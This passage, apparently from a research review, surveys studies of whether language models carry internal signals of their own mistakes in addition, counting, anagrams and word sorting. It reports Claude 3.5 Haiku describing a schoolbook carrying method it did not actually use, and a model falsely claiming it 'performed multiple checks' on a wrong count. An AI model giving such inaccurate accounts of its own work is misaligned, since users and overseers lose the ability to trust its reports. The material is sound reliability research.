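digit = 10 × θ / 360°

The two products are the coordinates of a point, and atan2 returns that point's angle, from 0 to 360 degrees. The second line rescales the angle to a number between 0 and 10.

An ordinary linear probe, which rounds a single weighted sum to the nearest digit, did poorly at every layer because the digits are arranged in a circle. The probe's output rises steadily in one direction, so different digits on the circle can get the same value. For the digits 2 to 9 placed 36 degrees apart, the best-fitting linear formula gives about 3.2 for both 2 and 4, and about 7.8 for both 7 and 9. Logistic regression also uses weighted sums, but it learns separate weights for each digit and picks the digit with the highest score. It matched the circular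 probe, as did an MLP probe with 512 hidden units. A rounded linear regression was enough for the list counts that Ait Hou and colleagues studied, so models need not arrange all quantities in the same way.

These data only partly test the circle. No answer begins with 0 or 1, so the probe was never tested on placing 0 next to 9, and an incomplete circle would work equally well. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 0 and 9 were far apart in another model, Qwen3-4B.

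### Comparing the output with the truth

One set of probes learned to predict the digit that Gemma would write, and another learned to predict the true digit. Both reached 90% accuracy or more in the last layers. The first result is unsurprising, since the final hidden state determines the next token. The second is more informative because Gemma gets half of these sums wrong, so a probe that merely copied its output would predict the true digit only half the time. Even if the truth probe was right on every sum that Gemma solved, 90% overall accuracy means it was also right on at least 80% of the sums that Gemma failed.

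In an invented example, the model receives 652 + 185, whose answer is 837. The output probe finds an angle of 252 degrees, which means a hundreds digit of 7, and the truth probe finds 288 degrees, which means 8. The digits differ, so the detector flags the sum before the model writes 737.

Sun and colleagues tried five detectors. Three compare separately trained circular, logistic or MLP probes in this way. A fourth trains two circular probes together to predict whether the answer is right. The fifth is a single MLP classifier that makes the same prediction without an explicit comparison. In late layers, most of the detectors were over 90% accurate and the best reached 95.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues used the single classifier in their later experiments because it performed best, so the explicit comparison is not essential. The results were similar for a mixture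 of addition and subtraction, for numbers up to 99,999, and for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with a different tokenizer.

These accuracies apply to balanced data, but Gemma normally gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers. Among 10,000 ordinary sums, it would flag 99 of the 104 errors and 495 right answers, or five false alarms for each error caught.

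### Does the probe do the addition?

Sun and colleagues tested whether the truth probe adds the two numbers itself. They trained MLP probes at layer 5 to identify each digit of both numbers, and accuracy ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the digit. The information needed for the sum is therefore available by layer 5, but probes recover the answer's hundreds digit reliably only in deep layers. If a probe did the whole addition, it should have recovered that digit at layer 5 too.

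This argument has a gap, because a probe with 560 training examples may be unable to learn addition from six separate digits but able to learn a short last step, such as adding a carry to a column total, once the model has computed both. Sun and colleagues' conclusion allows for this. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information, which the model's output layer may fail to decode fully, than that the hidden state contains a clean copy of the right answer.

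Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this partial information might be the last digit of the column total and the carry from the columns to its right. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and probed the final layer just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer. Logistic probes read the last digit of the column total with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. A probe for the true digit then only has to combine the two.

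### Sums close to a carry

The carry seems to be the weaker part. Wen and colleagues describe it with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = (total of the next column) / 10 + (total of the column after that) / 100 + …

The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the hundreds digit of 652 + 185, Φ is 13/10 + 7/100 = 1.37. For 652 + 149 it is 9/10 + 11/100 = 1.01. Both sums carry 1, but the second only just does. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of Φ, and that it drops or adds a carry when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ the size of the noise, then

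P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. A noise level of 0.05 reproduces Qwen's error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80). With that much noise, a model would lose the carry in 652 + 149 about 42% of the time and almost never in 652 + 185, so the invented failure above would be a rare one. Gemma's noise on two-number sums may differ. The account does explain why 93% of Qwen's errors at the fifth digit were off by exactly one.

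This clustering also raises a doubt about the detectors. If Gemma's errors follow the same pattern, most of its wrong answers come from sums close to a carry boundary, and most of its right answers from sums further away. A detector could then beat guessing just by recognising sums close to a boundary, without picking up anything about how the model handled the particular sum. Sun and colleagues balanced their data by digit and correctness, but did not match right and wrong answers on closeness to a carry boundary. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a probe trained only on correctness reached 82.4%, compared with 94.9% for the true digit and 98.8% for the output. They conclude that the hidden state changes gradually between right and wrong, with no sharp error signal.

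A model may not use a carry to compute a sum even if the carry can be read from its hidden states. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested for a carry variable in a Llama model by swapping hidden states between sums with and without a carry. The test seemed to succeed, but the carry and the tens digit of the answer always changed together in those pairs. The test failed completely on random pairs, where one could change without the other.

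### Word problems and second attempts

Sun and colleagues also tested their detectors on addition steps in GSM8K word problems. They replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones and had Gemma write each step as a short equation. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate. Detectors trained only on plain sums did nearly as well, at about 85%. When Gemma reasoned in free-form text, the accuracy of the best detector trained on plain sums fell to 72%.

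The equation format probably helped, because it keeps the steps close to plain sums. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained to read numbers in artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. Their results also suggest that addition is a poor guide to other operations. When the model's answer was wrong, a probe at some layer recovered the right one in 57% of subtraction cases, 26% of multiplication cases and 94% of division cases. These figures are generous because success at any one layer counted.

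When their best detector flagged a step, Sun and colleagues added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo the equation. Out of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 incorrect ones and 22 correct ones. The most successful messages fixed 21 of the flagged errors (11.8%) and spoiled none of the correct steps. Sun and colleagues describe the set as roughly balanced between correct and incorrect steps, which would mean that the detector missed almost half of the errors and that the second attempts fixed about 6% of all errors.

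The method did worse on Wen and colleagues' long sums. It corrected only 0.08% of wrong digits, and overall digit accuracy fell from 86.3% to 79.9%. That fall is hard to reconcile with their report that 99.98% of the right digits stayed unchanged. They raised accuracy to 89.6% by instead overriding the model's digit whenever it conflicted with probes for the column total and the carry.

In both experiments an outside program detects the error, so a correction does not show that the model itself uses the signal. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that computing a sum and checking one are structurally separate inside language models, and suggests that this is why smaller models often fail to detect even simple arithmetic errors. A hidden state can therefore support both readings even if no later layer compares them.

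### Counting objects in images

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) applied the same comparison to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters counted between one and nine objects, mostly in artificial images of coloured shapes. As with lists, probes often recovered the right count when the model's answer was wrong. The accuracy of truth probes levelled off in earlier layers, while that of output probes peaked near the final layer.

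For InternVL2-1B, the smallest model, the error detectors scored above 90% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found. This score needs a different baseline from Sun and colleagues' 50%. InternVL2-1B miscounts about 74% of the artificial images, so flagging every image would already give an F1 for errors of

2 × 0.74 / (1 + 0.74) = 0.85

El-Shangiti and colleagues also give an example of a detector that picks up only difficulty. Detectors scored highly even on the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model runs. The researchers attribute this to crowded scenes, because images with more objects look denser and also lead to more mistakes. The same shortcut could raise detectors' scores on the language model's own layers.

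Their second-attempt experiment has controls that Sun and colleagues' experiment lacked. One is to ask the model to reconsider every answer. Another is to ask it to reconsider randomly chosen answers, as many as the detector flags. The table gives the accuracy on images with mixed colours and shapes.

| Model | One attempt | Random second attempts | Detector chooses | Always a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
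| InternVL2-1B | 26.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% | 23.5% |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6% | 45.7% | 50.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.5% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 80.3% | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Most of the largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, did not depend on which answers the detector flagged, since second attempts on randomly chosen answers gained 11 points. The detector matters more for InternVL2-1B, where indiscriminate second attempts lower accuracy. But that model corrected only 8% to 17% of its flagged errors, depending on the images and the detector. The model was told in the prompt that its first count was definitely wrong, and a random guess among the eight other counts would be right 12.5% of the time. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the information that the first count was wrong, with little recounting by the model.

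In the same model, El-Shangiti and colleagues shifted the hidden state away from the probe's direction for the model's count and towards the probe's direction for the true count. Accuracy on the mixed images rose from about 27% to 46%, while random shifts did not help. Later layers therefore respond to these directions. But the researchers needed the true count to choose the shift, so the experiment does not show that the model can make the correction by itself.

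### The model's account of its method

None of these experiments involved asking the model how it arrived at its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, how it had worked out one sum, 36 + 59. They also replaced parts of the network with an approximation built from features, which are units that often respond to recognisable patterns, and traced which features led to the answer.

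The trace showed two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the result as "near 92". The other works out the last digit exactly, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, writing that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. A trace of the answer in this longer conversation showed the same features as before.

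Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a trace describes their approximation of the model more directly than it describes the model. But an intervention on the model itself supports the role of the addition-table feature. To find the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, the model had to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes another departure from the schoolbook method, in which largely independent circuits handle the ones, tens and hundreds, and separate mechanisms probably handle the carries.

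Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how Haiku adds and how it says it adds to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process. Haiku's answer was right, so this case is about how it reports its method, not its confidence. But a model that had dropped a carry could give the same explanation, so its claim to have carried the 1 would not be evidence that it did.

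## Counting long runs of identical symbols

Most of the counting and addition experiments used small models that had to answer without reasoning first. Stronger models that can reason first also fail at a longer, simpler counting task. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter appeared. The models had no tools, and every model whose limit could be established lost count well before 3,000 items, the longest string the researchers were prepared to use.

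### Counting capacity

Dai and Fan start with a string of one item and lengthen it step by step, usually asking one question per length. The prompt requires a single integer, and only the exact count is correct. The counting capacity is the length that best divides the results into shorter strings the model mostly counts correctly and longer strings it mostly gets wrong.

For a cut after length k, let p₁ be the share of right answers up to k and p₂ the share beyond it. The fit requires p₁ > ½ > p₂ and chooses the k with the highest log-likelihood,

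ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + e₁ ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + e₂ ln(1 − p₂)

where c₁ and e₁ are the numbers of correct and erroneous answers up to k, and c₂ and e₂ the numbers beyond it. Suppose a model gets lengths 1 to 10 right except 7, and lengths 11 to 20 wrong except 13. A cut at 10 gives p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −6.5. A single success rate of 50% for the whole row gives −13.9. Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it improves the fit by more than ln n, where n is the number of questions. Here the improvement is 7.4 and ln 20 is 3.0, so the capacity is 10.

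A model's first mistake would be a poor measure of how far it can count, because it is usually an isolated slip. Dai and Fan made 296 measurements, counting a model twice if they tested it both with and without reasoning. In 284 of them, the model gave an exact answer for at least one run longer than the one it first got wrong.

The median capacity was 50 items. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning had the highest, at 627, while Claude Fable 5 reached 317, GPT-5.6 Sol 96 and Claude Sonnet 5 89. Newer models were not reliably better. Anthropic's Opus line fell from 622 in version 4.6 to 133 in version 4.8. The median rose from 35 for the 2023 models, of which there were only four, to 56 for the 2026 models, while the median context window (the amount of text a model accepts at once) grew about eightyfold.

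Accuracy collapses abruptly. When Dai and Fan pooled five further scans of Claude Fable 5, its accuracy was at least 80% at 313 items and 20% or less by 345. Across the rescanned models, the median width of this fall was one tenth of the model's capacity. Repeated scans often agree closely, but a single scan can differ from the others by 20% to 30%, so the figures of 89 and 96 don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol counts better than Claude Sonnet 5.

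Capacity also depends on the string's format. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when the items were letters separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were section signs (§). A counter that worked on abstract items would not be so sensitive to format. Across a wide range of models, though, the choice of model matters more than the format. In a comparison of 16 models and 11 formats, the model accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the format for 6%. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within models, so tokenization is again a poor explanation.

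### What reasoning changes

For 77 models, Dai and Fan could compare the same weights with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
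| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Some models gained far more than the zero median, chiefly DeepSeek models that count only to 10 or 15 without reasoning. The median also includes 16 models that ran out of tokens before their count clearly failed. When Dai and Fan quadrupled the token limit for these models, the median change rose from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still had no definite counting limit, so the study doesn't establish how far they can count with reasoning.

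Reasoning helped models follow objects through a series of swaps much more than it helped them count. It raised their capacity on the swap task in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, while their counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. Claude Sonnet 5 could also follow a chain of 299 links from word to word, and it kept a correct running total through all 320 changes that Dai and Fan tested.

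Their explanation is that written reasoning helps when a model can tie each note to a place in the input. After reading "swap the box and the drawer", a model can write down where every object is, then find the next swap by its wording. When it is counting a row of identical letters, a note such as "40 so far" is less useful because nothing marks which letter is the forty-first.

A copying test complicates this account. Claude Sonnet 5 exactly reproduced strings of up to 448 identical letters, five times as many as the 89 it could count. It must have some way of keeping its place, or at least of stopping at the right point. If it numbered each letter as it copied, it might count much further.

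The models' written reasoning suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 247, the model copied the string or wrote a numbered list, then reported where its own text ended. Some lists ran past the true end, and others stopped at a round number. Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised capacity, but the only changes they tested were switching reasoning on and off and adding long neutral text. They did not try detailed instructions for numbering a copy.

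### Do models register that they have lost count?

Past their limits, models often miscount by a fixed amount, usually between one and five items, though it may be 50 or 100 on longer strings. They also give the same round numbers for many different lengths.

Past the limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in only nine of 56 answers. Of the 47 wrong answers, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was correct in 49 of the 56. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, the model was right on 233 of 240 strings, the longest of which had 479 items. The model had therefore kept part of the count and dropped a hundred.

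The model also made this error when it wrote its answer in words, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items, so writing digits isn't the cause. The model reasons before answering and may drop the hundred at that stage. Readers can't tell from the answer alone that it is wrong, because 197 looks as precise as 297.

Round numbers are more ambiguous. A model could answer 100 because some internal state marks the count as lost, or, without any such state, because its numbered lists tend to stop at round numbers such as 100, as they did in 125 of the traces. A user could treat round answers with suspicion, though Dai and Fan did not measure how well roundness predicts an error.

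The researchers checked whether models followed the instruction to return only an integer. Of 45,287 replies, 8.6% did not. Most of these either contained step-by-step counting or were blank, usually because the model had used up its tokens on reasoning. Only 21 were text without a readable number, so few replies could have been outright refusals. The classification has no category for hedges or admitted guesses, so their frequency is unknown.

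One trace does contain an admission. A model with a capacity of 132 stopped counting a longer string at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was correct. Another model answered 36 for a string of 37, a length well within its capacity of 119. It had shown no counting but wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count". In these two cases, the model that expressed less confidence was the one that answered correctly.

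In 434 of the 697 wrong traces, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. These traces may not accurately show how the model computed its answer, and some companies provide only a summary of them.

The amount of reasoning may be a better sign. In one model, median output jumped from 1,400 tokens over the ten questions before the limit to 21,000 over the ten after it. Many models also recounted until they ran out of tokens, sometimes after reaching the right number. Their processing evidently changes when counting becomes unreliable. But longer strings require more tokens even when the model succeeds, and Dai and Fan did not test whether token use separates right from wrong answers for strings of the same length.

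Nor did they measure the models' confidence. Even a drop in confidence past the limit could simply reflect the length of the string.

A stricter test could use the narrow range of lengths around the limit, where a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In the repeated scans, outcomes at a given length agreed about as often as independent random draws would. A confidence rating that distinguished correct from wrong attempts at the same length could not be relying on length.

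### The count inside six open-weight models

Dai and Fan also looked for the count in the hidden states of six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They trained linear probes at four depths on the last token of the prompt, using strings within each model's capacity. On lengths left out of training, the probes explained at least 94% of the variance in the count at every depth. After rounding, probes in early layers were the most accurate, giving the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. At the last layer, this share was 20 to 50 percentage points lower.

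Venkatesh found that probe scores also fell in the final layer of two small Qwen models that counted ten repeated words correctly, so a decline towards the output does not necessarily mean that the answer will be wrong.

In a string of identical items, the count and the length always change together, so Dai and Fan mixed the target with other items to vary the two separately. The original probes did not work on the mixed strings, as expected if they had relied partly on length. New probes recovered the count to within one item in 43% to 86% of cases, but exactly in only 19% to 29%. The models were exactly right 10% to 48% of the time. The models therefore contain information about the count that is separate from length, though it is less precise than the first results suggest.

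Past the limit, the probe reading from the earliest layer examined still rose with the true count, but more slowly. The reading from the last layer fell as the count rose, in all six models. Suppose both readings are 50 at a model's limit of 50 items, and each extra item then adds 0.4 to the early reading and subtracts 1 from the late one. At 55 items, the readings would be 52 and 45.

No probe gave the exact count in more than 11% of cases past the limit, which was worse than the models' own answers. On the short lists discussed earlier, by contrast, probes recovered most of the counts that the models missed. Some of this difference may come from the probes, because Dai and Fan trained them on shorter strings and applied them to longer ones. Ait Hou and colleagues' list probe also failed completely outside its training range. Training new probes on strings past the limit would help settle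 this.

Studying more models also changed the researchers' account of the failure. In the May 2026 version of the paper, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan examined mainly one model, Gemma 3 27B, in which the linear pattern disappeared at the point where counting failed. They compared the model's counting to counting on fingers, because it uses a finite set of internal states that eventually runs out. The revised paper, from November, reports a weakened signal that survives in early layers but doesn't reach the answer.

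#### Editing the count

To test whether the models use the readable count, Dai and Fan edited it. If a probe reads the count as ĉ = w·h + b, the smallest change that makes it read a target t is

h′ = h + (t − ĉ) w / (w·w)

For a string of 20 letters, such an edit could make the probe read 40. If the output depended on that direction, the answer should move towards 40. Edits at the last token of the prompt left the answer unchanged almost everywhere. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, where extreme edits in late layers sometimes produced one particular wrong number, whatever the target.

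The edits were large enough that their size alone does not explain the result. In the last layer of one model, an edit of 20 counts moved the hidden state by 57% of the distance between real states for those counts. Replacing the whole last-layer state with one from another prompt transferred the first token of that prompt's answer in all 20 trials for each model. It still did so when the researchers restored the original value along the probe's direction. The probe thus reads the count from a direction that correlates with the answer but does not determine it.

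The models do use their count to some extent. Dai and Fan also shifted the count-related part of the hidden states at the positions of the letters. In middle layers of three models, each added item moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 on average. The same edit at only the last token had little effect.

This edit was much broader than the one along the probe's direction, because the part it changed accounted for 64% to 99.9% of the variation in those states. The other three models did not respond to it, and past the limit its effect was at most 0.1 per item.

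Another experiment replaced the states of the last eight to twelve letters with those from a string of a different length, then added more letters. If a model continues from a count carried in those states, replacing states from a 20-letter string with states from a 30-letter string and adding five letters should make it answer 35 instead of 25. The answer matched the prediction exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. These models therefore build on a count carried by recent letters.

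In Gemma, a similar replacement also changed where the model placed objects after a series of swaps. When the model could reason, it reread the swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. This supports the idea that reasoning can repair a faulty internal state if the text contains a usable record.

All these experiments concern the count itself. Dai and Fan did not train a probe to predict whether the answer would be right, so they leave open whether the models carry a correctness signal. If the models do, an edit like this one could test whether the output depends on that signal.

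### Consistency on easy questions

Models also fail intermittently on easy questions that are more ordinary than those about strings of hundreds of identical letters. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions about text and images. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

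The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues asked each one repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). Dai and Fan's catalogue does not include that model.

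Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four attempts, so these percentages are not failure rates for easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

The gap between a model's score on single attempts and its score for getting a question right on all four attempts helps show whether its failures can be predicted from the question. Suppose one model always fails the same three questions in a hundred, and another has a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt. Both score 97% on single attempts. Over four attempts, the first is consistently right on 97% of the questions and the second on 0.97⁴, or about 89%. A list of hard questions would identify every failure of the first model, but it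 wouldn't help with the second, which is equally likely to fail on any question.

When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for at least one success in four attempts, the five best models all scored 100%, even across groups of variants. In this respect, they resemble the second model. To predict their remaining errors, a detector would have to identify failed attempts at questions the model can answer.

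## Anagrams and word sorting

A reader can catch a miscount, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash's answer of 197 for 297 items, only by counting again. Wrong anagram answers are easier to catch. If a model unscrambles "ormf" as "farm", anyone can see that "ormf" has no "a", even without knowing the solution. Similarly, one pair of neighbours in the wrong order shows that a list is sorted incorrectly. In principle, a model could therefore catch its own failures on these tasks, even on items it cannot solve.

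### Finding an answer and checking it

A set of n different letters has n! arrangements, or 24 for four letters, 720 for six and 40,320 for eight. Trying them one by one may take thousands of attempts, but checking a candidate only requires confirming that it uses exactly the given letters and appears in the dictionary. A computer can avoid the search by filing every dictionary word under its letters in alphabetical order, so that "form" and "from" both appear under "fmor". A language model would have to learn something equivalent during training.

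The gap between solving and checking is smaller for sorting than for anagrams. Seventeen words have about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ possible orders. In the worst case, each comparison of two words rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so sorting them takes at least 49 comparisons. Checking a finished list takes 16 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours, plus a check that no word is missing.

A check helps only if it doesn't share the fault that produced the answer. A model that loses track of the letters when unscrambling "ormf" may misread them again when it checks the answer "farm". It should have less trouble rejecting "fomr", since that only requires knowing English spelling. A model that reasons in writing can spell out both strings to compare them, but one that answers at once has to compare them within its layers.

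### From GPT-3 to later models

In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on scrambled words. The easier anagrams kept the first two and last two letters in place, while the harder ones kept only the first and last. An eight-letter word with no repeated letters has 24 possible arrangements in the easier version and 720 in the harder. When the prompt included solved examples, GPT-3 got 40.2% of the easier anagrams right and 15.1% of the harder ones.

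GPT-3 had practically no success at writing words backwards. Reversing a word requires no search, since the rule determines every letter of the answer, so this failure suggests that the model had trouble handling letters. It may have done better on anagrams because it could guess a familiar word from a few letters in the right places. It probably had not memorized the solutions, because when OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for overlaps with the test, they mostly found trivial cases such as "kayak", which reads the same in both directions.

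More recently, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 150 word-unscrambling puzzles. The models solved 57% on average. This test is harder than the one given to GPT-3 because any letter can move and the prompt contains no solved examples, but easier in that it accepts every valid solution. The average does not show how small and large models differ, and newer versions such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since come out. Still, the tested models failed often enough for a study of self-assessment.

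### Rating the answer afterwards

Psychologists who study how people appraise a situation distinguish several judgments, such as how much effort it demands and how able they feel to cope. Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied this idea to language models. Each model answered a question and, in the same reply, rated its effort, understanding, ability and confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated how pleasant the task was and how the task affected its goals and self-esteem. The model always rated confidence last, so that this rating could not influence the others.

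The researchers then measured how well each rating predicted failure, counting high effort as a sign of failure. Across the standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average AUROC of 0.101 for the three proprietary models and 0.084 for the nine open ones. On a harder set of tasks, the gains were 0.067 and 0.089. The best rating was usually effort or ability, while pleasantness, goals and self-esteem predicted little.

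These gains partly reflect how the comparison works. Confidence is one of the seven ratings, so the best of the seven can never score below it, and some of the advantage may be luck. In another analysis in the same paper, the gain was smaller when the rating was fixed in advance. Averaged over groups of similar tasks, confidence had an AUROC of 0.664. Choosing the best rating for each group gave 0.710, a gain of nearly 5 points, while using effort for every group gave 0.682, a gain of about 2.

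Effort ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings do, partly because they are more spread out. Models gave the maximum confidence of 10 in 37.3% of cases, but the minimum effort of 1 in only 6.0%. Confidence ratings cannot distinguish right from wrong answers among the many rated 10.

#### What pooling does to AUROC

Pooling tasks can also raise AUROC, even if the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones within any task. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy questions and 10 of 100 hard ones, and rates its effort 2 on every easy question and 8 on every hard one. The rating is constant within each task, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Over all 200 questions, a randomly chosen right answer has a lower effort rating than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Counting each tie as half, the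 pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

The effect could be large in the data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared ways of asking models for confidence on a small set of tasks that includes unscrambling. The models' average accuracy was 89% on causal reasoning, 60% on reading comprehension, 57% on unscrambling and 4% on the pronunciation of Japanese characters. If these four tasks had equal numbers of questions, a rating based only on which task a question came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.82. The best ratings of effort or ability in that comparison scored between 0.83 and 0.89.

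The evidence on unscrambling itself is mixed, and neither of the two relevant results isolates anagrams. The paper places unscrambling in a domain of known failure modes, where it supplies 150 of the 196 standard questions. In that domain, confidence was the best predictor for more models than any other rating, contrary to the pooled result. The remaining questions test whether models recognise that something is unknowable, and models get 88% of them right, so confidence may have ranked first partly because it distinguished the two tasks. A different grouping combines unscrambling with four other tasks that apply a known procedure, including debugging code and finding a checkmate in one move. In that grouping, effort scored 0.730 and confidence 0.655.

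#### Difficulty and introspection

Self-ratings could also track how hard each question looks. To test this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate how hard each question would be for a language model. They measured how much a self-rating improved a statistical prediction of correctness, using McFadden's pseudo-R², which is zero when a predictor adds nothing. The table gives the improvement on the standard tasks, averaged over the twelve models.

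| Information already in the prediction | Added by effort | Added by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt and answer | 0.088 | 0.058 |
| Difficulty according to Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0078 | 0.0098 |

The contributions in the second row are small, though still statistically significant for most models, and effort no longer has an advantage. Another model that only reads the question can therefore provide most of what the self-ratings add beyond length.

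Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe that larger models report less effort on the same tasks, so the rating isn't a fixed property of the question. They mention this as support for the idea that the ratings reflect introspection, but they don't claim that the ratings do. A model could also give lower ratings because its training favoured assured answers, without monitoring its own work. The researchers suggest using probes to look for internal states behind the ratings.

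Anagrams also allow a simpler test. The models rated themselves after answering, so a low rating could come from comparing the answer with the given letters. Researchers could sort the wrong answers into those with the wrong letters, such as "farm" for "ormf", and those with the right letters that aren't words, such as "fomr". If models rated wrong answers lower than right ones for equally difficult anagrams, they may have checked their answers successfully. A difference in ratings between the two kinds of error would then suggest whether the models are better at checking the letters or at checking that the answer is a word.

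### Sorting by an altered alphabet

A word-sorting task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can fail even when its answer already contains everything it needs for a check. The benchmark has harder replacements for 23 older reasoning tasks that leading models had nearly mastered. One of the older tasks was to sort words alphabetically. In half of its replacement, the model receives a new alphabet, which may swap two letters, move one or two to the beginning or end, or change the order completely.

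In one example, the model has to sort seventeen words using an alphabet in which s and i are the last two letters. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote out the new alphabet correctly, ending in "z, s, i", but then listed the words in ordinary English order, with "immemorial" and "interpretations" before "madeira", and "sprue" and "subject" before "trafficked". Kazemi and colleagues observed this failure in some of their models but do not report how often it happened.

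Comparing the sixteen pairs of neighbouring words is enough to expose the error. Fourteen are in the right order under the new alphabet, but "interpretations" is wrongly placed before "madeira" and "subject" before "trafficked". If the model checked its list with the same habit that produced it, all sixteen pairs would look right. To catch the mistake, it would have to look up the letters in the alphabet it had written. An outside program could do the same using only the model's text.

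#### Finding the first mistake

The other half of the task, which tests checking directly, comes from BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset that Tyen and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model, sort lists of words step by step, and numbered the steps. The model under test has to give the number of the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not find reasoning errors, but could correct them when told where they were.

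Later models did much better. Kazemi and colleagues give only a combined score for the two halves of word sorting, but their bracket task consists entirely of questions from BIG-Bench Mistake. Each question requires a model to find the first error in a step-by-step attempt to close a sequence of brackets.

| Model | Word sorting, both halves | First mistake, brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 4.3% | 1.4% |
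| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.0% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 77.5% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models, lead by a wide margin on both tasks. The researchers made each task harder until two Gemini models scored below 70%, so the absolute scores depend on that choice of difficulty. All the models in the table are also old by late-2026 standards, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models.

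Finding the first mistake is harder than noticing a wrong answer. A model can reject a wrongly sorted list by finding one pair of words out of order, but to identify the first faulty step it must also verify every earlier step. GPT-4o could therefore do badly at finding the first mistake and still be able to tell a sorted list from an unsorted one. The model also didn't write the text it is checking, and it may detect another writer's errors more easily than errors that come from its own habits, such as a tendency to use English alphabetical order.

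### An experiment on anagrams

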